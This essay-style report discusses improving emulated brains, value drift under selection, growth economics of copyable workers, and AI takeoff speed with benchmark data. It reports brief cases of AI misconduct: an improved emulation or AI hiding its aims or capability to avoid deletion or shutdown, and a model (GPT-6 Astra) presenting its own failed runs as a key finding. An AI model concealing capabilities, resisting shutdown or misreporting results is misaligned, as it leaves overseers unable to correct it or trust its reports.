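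The simplest experiment is to change one number in the brain model, such as the rate at which a certain type of synapse strengthens. One group of copies gets the change, an otherwise identical group does not, and both attempt the same problems. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares emulation with genetic and surgical ways of raising intelligence, lists such A/B tests among emulation's advantages.

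Small improvements are expensive to detect. A standard rule of thumb for the number of attempts each group needs is:

attempts = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of problems that unmodified copies solve and d is the improvement in that share. If copies normally solve half of a set of one-hour problems, each group needs about 1,600 attempts to detect a rise to 55%, and about 40,000 to detect a rise to 51%. At $40,000 for an hour of emulated work, the two experiments would cost $128 million and $3.2 billion. At $200 an hour, they would cost $640,000 and $16 million. Starting the copies from the same saved state would reduce random variation and lower these figures. But a change that made the emulation quicker at puzzles could also leave it unable to finish a project six months later, and an hour-long test could miss that.

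Simulated drugs are a special case of this approach. Engineers would alter the equations for a chemical signal, either throughout the brain or in one region. They could choose any dose and remove it instantly, because the drug would not have to pass through a bloodstream or liver. They could also run the same person through the same morning with and without the drug. Hanson foresaw such experiments, with reruns from identical starting points, as a way to change what emulations want, though he did not advocate them. An hour might be enough to measure alertness, but tolerance or mania could take weeks to appear. The emulation also has to include the chemistry that the drug acts on, so one that left out most chemical signals to save computation would allow few of these interventions.

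What the *Overview* calls Algernon's law is a general reason to doubt that mild chemical changes would make an emulation much smarter. Under this law, if evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably reduces reproductive success overall. Evolution could easily have made a small adjustment to a brain chemical, so it would be surprising if one greatly increased intelligence without a drawback. The law doesn't apply where engineers' aims or resources differ from evolution's. Engineers don't care whether an emulation has children, and they can supply far more energy than our ancestors could have found in food.

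Hanson allows for some improvement. His book envisages a stage when 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If each raised productivity by 0.1% and their effects multiplied, productivity would be 2.7 times as high. But the tweaks might overlap or conflict, and *Variations* predicts that after an early burst of discoveries, new ones would arrive slowly and perhaps add little.

### Selecting among variants

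Engineers could also try many random changes at once, keep the best variant, copy it and repeat. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight and no understanding of minds. The process took perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms.

An emulation project would start from a working human brain, so it would need only a tiny part of that search. It could also select much more strictly for intelligence than nature did. Its progress in each round would be roughly:

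gain = i × ρ × σ − m

The best variant's test score is i standard deviations above the average. The correlation between test scores and the ability the engineers want is ρ, the spread in ability among the variants is σ, and a round of random changes lowers ability by m on average. Suppose σ is two IQ points and m is one.

| Correlation between test and ability | Gain from the best of 1,000 | Gain from the best of 1,000,000 |
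|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.8 | 4.2 points | 6.8 points |

Improving the test helps more than trying a thousand times as many variants. With a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 variants, 20 rounds would add about 45 points. If each round took a subjective year, emulations running at five times human speed would finish in four years. On these assumptions, lack of understanding would not delay improvement for long.

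The assumptions could easily be too generous. If a round of changes lowered intelligence by four points on average instead of one, the best of 1,000 variants would be worse than the original. Random changes to individual synapses would probably do at least that much harm, because they would scramble memories. Changes to a few hundred general settings, such as how readily a type of neuron fires, look more promising. Cost would also be a serious obstacle at first. At $40,000 per machine-hour, testing 1,000 variants for ten weeks would cost about $70 billion per round.

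Improvement could accelerate if the improved emulations helped to design the next round. Yudkowsky stresses that natural selection could not work this way, since *Homo erectus* did not use its intelligence to choose later mutations. He also allows that minds below some level of ability may be unable to usefully improve themselves, just as mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. People have never been able to experiment on their own brains in this way, so nobody knows whether human intelligence is high enough.

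The template need not be human either. *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015) considers a scenario in which an emulated bonobo takes one to ten years to reach human-level ability. The post uses this scenario to illustrate a risk, not because it is especially likely. If it happened, the first human-level emulation would be based on a bonobo, and its developers would already have a working method for raising intelligence and no obvious reason to stop at human level.

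### Why selection would change values

Selecting for test scores would also change traits that nobody was testing. Suppose engineers choose the highest scorer from 1,000 variants in each round. A value unrelated to the scores, such as concern for strangers, would still change at random each time, and after 25 rounds the typical total change would be five times the change in one round. If the value instead had a correlation of −0.2 with test scores, it would also fall by an average of about 0.65 standard deviations per round, or about 16 over 25 rounds, measured against the spread among variants in one round.

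The *Overview* notes that structures below the cortex strongly influence what people want, and that they are more varied than the cortex and harder to model. Modellers who filled gaps in their model with whatever made the emulation perform well could change its motives without noticing.

The choice of people would add to the problem, because random changes produce many damaged copies and only emulations that tolerated this would agree to the programme. Owners might also change motives on purpose. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists modifying motivations among the ways a digital mind could improve itself. A company could weaken an emulation's interest in friends and leisure to get more work from it, but people could then no longer predict its behaviour from their knowledge of human beings.

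Engineers could reduce these changes by stopping after a modest gain or by giving each improved version time to examine its own values before the next round. Both precautions slow progress, so a team in a close race would be tempted to skip them.

### Bigger brains and links to software

An emulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so engineers could add neurons, but it would be difficult to know how to connect them. According to the *Overview*, white matter (the long fibres that join distant regions) makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Larger brains seem to need a greater share of long-distance wiring, and nobody has a wiring plan for a brain larger than a human's. Until the emulation learned to use its new neurons, their signals could interfere with its thinking.

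Engineers could measure the benefit by comparing an enlarged emulation with an ordinary copy given the same training. An enlarged adult brain might need months or years to show any gain. Growing a larger brain from infancy might work better, but Hanson doubted that early emulation technology could model development correctly, and one trial would take 20 subjective years.

A brain with ten times as many synapses would also need about ten times the memory, and the owner could instead use the same chips to run ten ordinary copies. If a tenfold rise in researchers yields about 3.2 times the progress (λ = 0.5), the enlarged mind would have to be more than 3.2 times as productive as one copy to be the better use of the chips.

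Linking an emulation directly to other software is harder than it looks. The *Overview* estimates that present brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Emulation removes that obstacle because a program can read or set the activity of any neuron. But programmers don't know how to transform neural signals in a way that helps a person think, so the emulation would have to learn to use the link by practice. The link's benefit should be measured against the same emulation using the same software through a virtual screen, which might work nearly as well. Tests would take weeks or months, and a faulty link could cause distraction or false perceptions.

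Engineers could instead link two emulations. Copies of one person start out with matching brain regions, and Hanson thinks they could read the surface of each other's minds by putting those regions into matching states. This would speed up communication within a team. The *Overview* says it is less clear that joining two brains would greatly improve their ability to solve deep problems.

### What engineers could undo

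Small chemical changes affect people a great deal. A few drinks weaken judgement, and steroid treatment can make a calm person manic. Hanson expected that an almost accurate brain model with errors in the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Salamon and Shulman thought people could improve emulations by trying variations, but warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

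The usual reply is that engineers, unlike a surgeon who damages a patient's brain, can test a copy and return to the saved original if something goes wrong. This works well for obvious harm such as seizures or confusion, because engineers need only one success and the failures don't carry over into the next version.

Restoring the original emulation works less well when the harm is slow or subtle, because engineers must first recognise that something is wrong. By then the modified emulation may have run for years in thousands of copies. A smarter emulation might also hide its new aims if it realised that revealing them would lead to its deletion. Restoring the original also does not help the damaged copies, whose suffering may be the strongest reason to forbid such experiments.

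### The example of neural networks

Artificial neural networks are strong evidence that people can improve a mind without understanding it. A large language model contains many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody chose them individually, and researchers cannot say what most of them do. Developers have still made these systems far more capable, and groups of AI agents now do important research in mathematics.

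They did it with an automatic procedure:

1. The network produces an output, such as a prediction of the next word in a text.
2. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is.
3. A calculation works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much.
4. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another example.

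For each weight, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

The calculation covers all the weights together and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. If engineers instead tested a human brain's synapses one at a time, they would need 170 trillion tests to learn which way to adjust each one.

An emulation is also a program with adjustable numbers, so engineers could try to train it in the same way. Neurons either fire or don't, which makes the calculation awkward, but approximations exist. The number of steps is a more practical difficulty, because an hour of thought takes 36 million steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the calculation has to trace a mistake at the end back through all of them.

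It is also unclear what the loss should measure. If it measured the mismatch with recordings of the template's brain, training would improve the emulation only to human level. Scores on mathematics or programming problems would allow further progress, and AI developers already train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But improvement on those tasks might not carry over to original research, and training would also adjust the synapses that hold the person's memories and values. Success in research would be the best measure, but it is rare and can take years to judge.

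A better understanding of the brain might eventually remove the need for blind methods. Researchers could record every neuron in an emulation, replay a thought exactly and switch off any circuit, none of which they can do in a living person. But AI researchers have this kind of access to their own networks and still can't fully explain how a large one works. Full access to an emulated brain would help neuroscientists a great deal, but it might not make the brain easy to redesign within a few years.

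The history of neural networks suggests that not understanding a system does little to slow its improvement when developers can measure success easily and automatically and don't mind what else changes. A laboratory that wanted to keep its emulated people sane and recognisable would have no such measure, and would have to mind what else changed. A laboratory that cared only about performance could start ordinary AI training from the emulated brain and might pass human level much sooner, but the result might no longer have human motives.

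## How fast an economy of copyable workers would grow

Emulated minds could make the economy grow much faster even if they never became smarter. Factories can turn out machines quickly, but a skilled adult takes about 20 years to raise and train. That limit would disappear if a company could add workers by buying computers to run copies of an emulation. Hanson has argued since the 1990s that this change could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to a month or less.

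### Workers as a kind of capital

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is yearly output, K is capital such as factories and machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is usually about a third, so doubling the capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 26%. Each new machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to use it. Lasting growth therefore needs more workers or better technology, and both increase slowly.

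Now suppose that investors can buy an emulated worker for a price P. They will buy emulations while these earn a higher return than factories, and factories while those earn more, until the two returns are equal. At that point a share α of all invested wealth, W, is in ordinary capital and the rest is in emulations. Once emulations far outnumber human workers, K is αW and L is (1 − α)W / P, and the formula becomes:

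Y = B × W, where B = A × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) / P^(1 − α)

Doubling the capital now doubles the output. Economists call this an AK model. B is the output from each dollar of capital, and it also equals an emulation's yearly wage divided by its price. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then:

growth rate = s × (wage / price) − δ

The doubling time is 0.69 divided by this rate. Nothing in the formula shrinks as the economy gets larger, so growth doesn't slow down.

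The wage in the formula is what emulations earn once they are numerous, which is less than people earn now. Suppose a human worker today uses $270,000 of capital and produces $90,000 a year, of which $60,000 is wages. Suppose also that a tenth of all capital wears out each year.

| Price of an emulation | Its yearly wage | Wage / price | Doubling time if owners reinvest half of output | Doubling time if they reinvest four-fifths |
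|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | $40,000 | 25% | 28 years | 6.9 years |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 100% | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $2,500 | $10,000 | 400% | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |

An emulation would have to cost about $600 for the economy to double every month, even with four-fifths of output reinvested. If it cost more than $540,000, it would earn a lower return than a factory, and investors wouldn't buy it. If prices halved every two years, they would take nearly ten years to fall from $540,000 to $20,000, so growth would speed up over about a decade unless emulations were already cheap when they first worked.

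### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes this mechanism but doesn't estimate a growth rate. The number of emulations could rise as fast as factories built the hardware and lenders supplied the money. Hanson also expected some delay while emulations learned new jobs, because most of their early colleagues would be people working at ordinary human speed.

He put numbers on the idea four years later. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats computers as a separate kind of capital because their price falls so quickly. He chose deliberately cautious assumptions, under which doubling every input less than doubles output and general technology improves at a fixed pace. The growth rate is:

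growth rate = (a + h × n + c × q) / (1 − k − c)

Here a is the growth of technology (1% a year), n is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and q is the rate at which computer prices fall (35%, which halves them every two years). The weights h, c and k measure how much human labour, computers and other capital contribute to production. He set k at 0.5. When machines take over human jobs, the weight of human labour moves to computers.

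| Who does the work | h | c | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, helped by computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Mostly machines, with some jobs only people can do | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Almost all the extra growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling when machines took over, the formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, the same as before. If emulation hardware became cheaper only as fast as memory has improved, by a factor of 1.6 every two years, the economy would double every 26 months instead of every 18.

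Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, also notes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Since nobody can measure these weights to within a hundredth, such models can show that very fast growth is possible, but not how fast it would be.

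### Doubling times in history

Hanson's other argument comes from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. Hanson modelled history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

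| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

To predict the next era, he assumed its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing it by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

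That narrow range is misleading. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The figure of 6.3 years is the doubling time his model predicted after a long transition to industry. A second model, a simple sum of four exponential curves, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Its range for the next doubling time runs from under three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the first model, but when he fitted both to data ending in 1900, the second predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, which was closer to the actual 37-fold than the first model's prediction of 22-fold.

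Robin Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from the economy's observed doubling time of 15 years and applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. He says the next doubling time would be between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months.

The history contains very few transitions to extrapolate from. Only two, to farming and to industry, are changes in economic growth, because growth in the earliest era is measured by brain size. The hunting era's growth rate is estimated from a handful of population estimates, and in *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson accepts that the data on early eras are "pretty poor".

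The same history fits a model without separate eras. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the growth rate as rising smoothly with output. On his preferred estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. In this model, farming and industry are small fluctuations around one accelerating curve, and Hanson's speed-ups no longer mark new eras. The median year in which the curve reaches infinite output is 2047. Roodman accepts that this is physically impossible and takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

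Recent growth shows no such acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long-run acceleration or on the recent slowdown.

By the time of *The Age of Em* in 2016, Hanson had settled on a doubling time of a few weeks. He relied on the historical trend and on the time today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, which his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts at a few weeks to a few months. He says a shortage of workers keeps the economy from growing that fast. The factory argument is better evidence than the historical trend because it identifies a cause that others can check.

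### Estimates since 2023

Economists often call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times its present pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but says high confidence is unwarranted. The main uncertainties include physical bottlenecks, the response of regulators and the speed of automation.

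This research is about AI, but most of it applies to emulations, since factories would make both kinds of worker. The most detailed recent estimate, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), uses US government tables that list what each of 398 sectors needs from the others. It assumes that robots and computers do all the work, that technology otherwise stays the same and that owners reinvest all output. If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year and double in about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran only as hard as they do now, doubling would take just over two years.

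Growth in this model is limited mainly by the need to build more mines, steel mills and power stations, not by labour. A $30,000 robot that did $260,000 of work a year would pay for itself in about six weeks, and even free labour would speed up growth only slightly.

This result weakens Hanson's argument from factories. A machine shop may well produce its own weight in machines within a few weeks, but the whole chain of industries behind it seems to need about a year to do the same. The result also casts doubt on the AK model's fastest doubling times. In that model, extra workers can make up for missing machines without limit, but a steel mill with ten times the staff would not make ten times the steel. With present production methods, about a year is a better estimate of the shortest possible doubling time, however cheap emulations become.

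Faster growth would require new ways of making things. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology might eventually allow doubling in days or weeks. Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling is closest to the third stage, so it depends on how soon emulated engineers could invent much better manufacturing.

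Physical work would also lag behind office work because it requires bodies. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that pace continued, annual production would reach 100 million in a little over six years.

### What happens to wages

Copying could push wages down even if the economy grew slowly. Hanson's 1994 example was a capable emulated contract lawyer with modest demands, who agrees to be copied whenever she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If nobody stops her, she alone could keep making copies until all contract lawyers earn only that minimum.

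In his growth model, wages rise before they fall. While machine workers cost more than they earn, nobody buys them, but ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers become profitable, investors buy more of them whenever wages exceed their cost. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, even though total output grows by 45% a year. For both to happen, the number of machine workers must double about every ten months.

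In *The Age of Em*, most wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation (hardware, energy and cooling) once owners have about 1,000 different people to copy and 1,000 useful ways to adjust the copied minds. Workers as a group still receive a larger share of world income than today, because there are so many of them.

Whether ordinary people gained would depend on what they owned. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire but that "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". People who owned property or shares in emulation companies could live very well, while those who had only their labor to sell could lose nearly all their income within a few years. Some human jobs might survive if customers would pay extra for human service. In the version of the model where people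 keep such jobs, their wages rise along with world output.

Hanson recommended that governments tax emulations and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He noted that the tax would, awkwardly, take money from emulations that were poor per copy and give it to comparatively rich humans.

### What could hold growth back

On present estimates, the most obvious obstacle is the price of hardware. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that an eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. An emulation that needed 20,000 such chips would therefore need about $1 billion of equipment. Working around the clock at $200 an hour, it would earn about $1.75 million a year, so the equipment would take about 600 years to pay for itself. Such emulations would add nothing to growth until their hardware became hundreds of times cheaper.

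Chip production could also limit growth more in an economy of emulations than in one of AI workers. One reader of the 2026 work suggested that chip factories might be a bottleneck, and the author answered that they make up too small a share of the required capital. The author assumed that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. If each emulated worker needed 2,500 servers, chip factories would dominate the economy.

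Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, explained that a single invention rarely transforms growth because when one input becomes much cheaper, the others become bottlenecks. Even nearly free electricity would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. To produce very rapid growth, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment. Copyable labour comes closer to this than anything else, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

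Copying workers would still leave land, minerals and slow natural processes, such as crop growth, as limits on production. If inputs that nobody can expand had a weight of 0.1 in production, a thousandfold increase in all other capital would cut the output per unit of capital by about half. With a weight of 0.3, it would fall to an eighth. Fixed inputs like these would slow growth only after the economy had become enormously larger, but an essential material without a substitute could stop it much sooner.

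The 2026 estimates suggest that most metals would not be a serious problem during the first few doublings. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might require two to three times as much equipment, but that would only reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is more of a problem because, with today's methods, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly, at least until these sources became cheaper.

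Energy also limits growth, regardless of how much money is available. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* measures how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build another. If solar panels took a year to do this, an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months, even if it used all its power to make more panels.

People may also prefer to consume some of what they produce. At moderate savings rates, the 2026 model's doubling time rises to about two years. Construction takes time too. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

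A reader of the same work asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Much of the output would be more emulations and the equipment they use, so the economy could double while each worker's income stayed the same or fell. In an arms race, governments could also use almost any amount of output.

Regulation might slow growth more than any of these physical limits. A government could ban copying, limit the number of emulations or take years to approve each new factory. Hanson doubted that bans would last without worldwide enforcement, because some country would allow emulations and grow rich. If its economy doubled every year for five years, it would become 32 times as large, while an economy growing at 3% a year would grow by 16%. He also warned that a delay could make the change more sudden, because computers would keep improving during the ban.

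### Slow by which clock

Growth could become explosive gradually. An economy that doubles every month grows by only about 2.3% a day. In Hanson's illustration of a transition beginning in 2041, the growth rate in the first noticeable year is only 6% higher than before. At today's growth rates, that would be a rise from about 3% to 3.2%, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. Within six years, output would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

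This kind of growth doesn't require cleverer minds either. In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson suggests that half the growth might come from making more emulations. Ten steps of innovation would then take 20 doublings of the economy, which he describes as a long age. But if the economy doubled every month, that would be 20 months.

Such an economy doubles 12 times in a year, so its output grows about 4,000-fold, as much as in 180 years at the present pace. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson writes that typical emulations might experience millennia during an era that lasts a calendar year or two. He made a similar point in 1994, predicting that fast emulations would write the history of the period and that history "cares little about how many times the earth spins".

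A transition could therefore be slow relative to the economy and still be extremely fast for biological people. If a legislature took 18 months to pass a law on emulated workers, an economy that doubled monthly would grow about 260,000-fold in that time. Hanson expects fast minds to take over key positions of authority, leaving human committees and regulators with little influence. Emulated officials running at 1,000 times human speed would have 83 subjective years to respond to each month of growth, but people would have to trust them with decisions that nobody else could review in time.

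If the economy doubled once a year instead, as the estimates for present manufacturing methods suggest, it would be 2.8 times as large after the same 18 months. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, but a human legislature could still pass a law, see how it worked and amend it before the economy had become unrecognizable.

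## Whether AI built from scratch also passes gradually through human level

The argument that emulation would make the transition more gradual assumes that AI built from scratch would jump past human level. Writers argued about this for years with little evidence beyond analogies. AI now matches or exceeds people in many kinds of work, so the assumption can be checked against its actual progress.

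### The case for a leap

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that human intelligence covers a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. A slow learner and Einstein have brains of nearly the same size and design, and they are much closer to each other in intelligence than either is to a mouse, even though the gap between them seems enormous to us. An AI that improved at a steady rate might spend many years below the human band and then cross it very quickly.

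Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a 2021 debate, uses a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year to illustrate how steady improvement could have sudden effects. Researchers publish a minor paper about a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky also expects the first AI that transforms the world to come from a new idea, when someone discovers how to make a machine truly intelligent. Similarly, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than taking a failed one and making its wings four times as long. He thinks the AI systems just before the transformative one may have little practical effect. His view resembles Bostrom's scenario of a single missing insight.

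His main evidence is human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to people each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. The second step took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison very forced, but it shows how short the interval between an AI as clever as a chimpanzee and one as clever as a person could be.

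### The case for continuity

Christiano expects people to build and use a slightly worse version of any useful machine first. He therefore predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

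He thinks the example of chimpanzees is misleading because evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so small changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to hire any salespeople, and whose sales leap when it finally does. AI companies are always looking for changes that would make their products more useful, so they should leave fewer large improvements undiscovered.

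Yudkowsky accepted that the curve might look different when developers aim for general ability, but he saw no strong reason to expect an almost general AI, with perhaps a tenth of the practical impact, to come first. He also doubted that economic output would give a warning, because regulators might keep imperfect AI products off the market for years, while a dangerous AI would not need approval. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide how capable it was.

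Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale for AI improvement whose units are equal, like the degrees on a thermometer. The same new model can therefore look like a large improvement on one measure and a small one on another. For the argument about emulation, the most useful measure is how much calendar time people have between AI that is too weak to worry about and AI that they cannot control.

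### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts looked for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress on measures that people cared about. It had verified only about five, though it knew of other likely ones. It then examined the arguments that AI would be an exception and found none convincing, but it treated the question as open.

One of those arguments is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so that finding it would bring most of the gains at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things but large jumps are rare. Developers may also already have the algorithm, deep learning, and need only more hardware and adjustments.

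Another argument for a sudden jump is that once developers finish a human-level AI, they can run it on a huge number of computers. But the same is true of any software, such as an audio player, and a new audio player usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it doesn't create one. This reply is weaker for emulation if, as Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed, an almost accurate emulation would not work.

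Games show that AI can take decades to cross the human range in a particular skill. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Programs for the board game Go improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, so they also played at amateur level for decades.

Later progress in Go fits Yudkowsky's view better. In 2012 the best programs were strong amateurs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its successors soon became much stronger. Christiano first estimated that this progress was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised his estimate to about ten, which would make it one of the rare large jumps. He attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs. If he is right, a similar jump is less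 likely in general AI, where companies now spend heavily and compete for every improvement.

### Task lengths and capability scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how AI compares with people over time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The fitted curve has this form:

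chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The table's figures for the first four models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those for the next two come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for the last come from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

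| Model | Year | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew almost 5,000-fold, or about 12 doublings, in roughly four years. This growth was very fast, but no model went directly from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take weeks.

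Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much larger training runs might produce such a jump in 2025. Instead, progress sped up without any very large jumps, and the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, although its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks because the old set had become too easy. According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

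The doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was a smaller improvement than it looks, and later gains were harder to make.

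Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The highest score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with six other record-holders in between. The largest step was 3.2 points, in April 2026, which is about two and a half months of progress at the average rate over those ten months. It came seven weeks after the previous record, so the model that set it was about one month ahead of the trend. The jumps that AI Impacts counts as large are ten years ahead.

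These scores don't rule out a later leap, and they cover only models that companies have released. But they fit Christiano's expectation of many small improvements much better than the idea that one discovery would take AI past human level.

### Work that a computer cannot check

Time horizons and benchmark scores come mainly from tasks with clear right answers. AI looks much less capable when people judge the work. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

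Epoch AI tested leading models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. People graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

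*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index. Two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a great deal in how useful they are to an employer.

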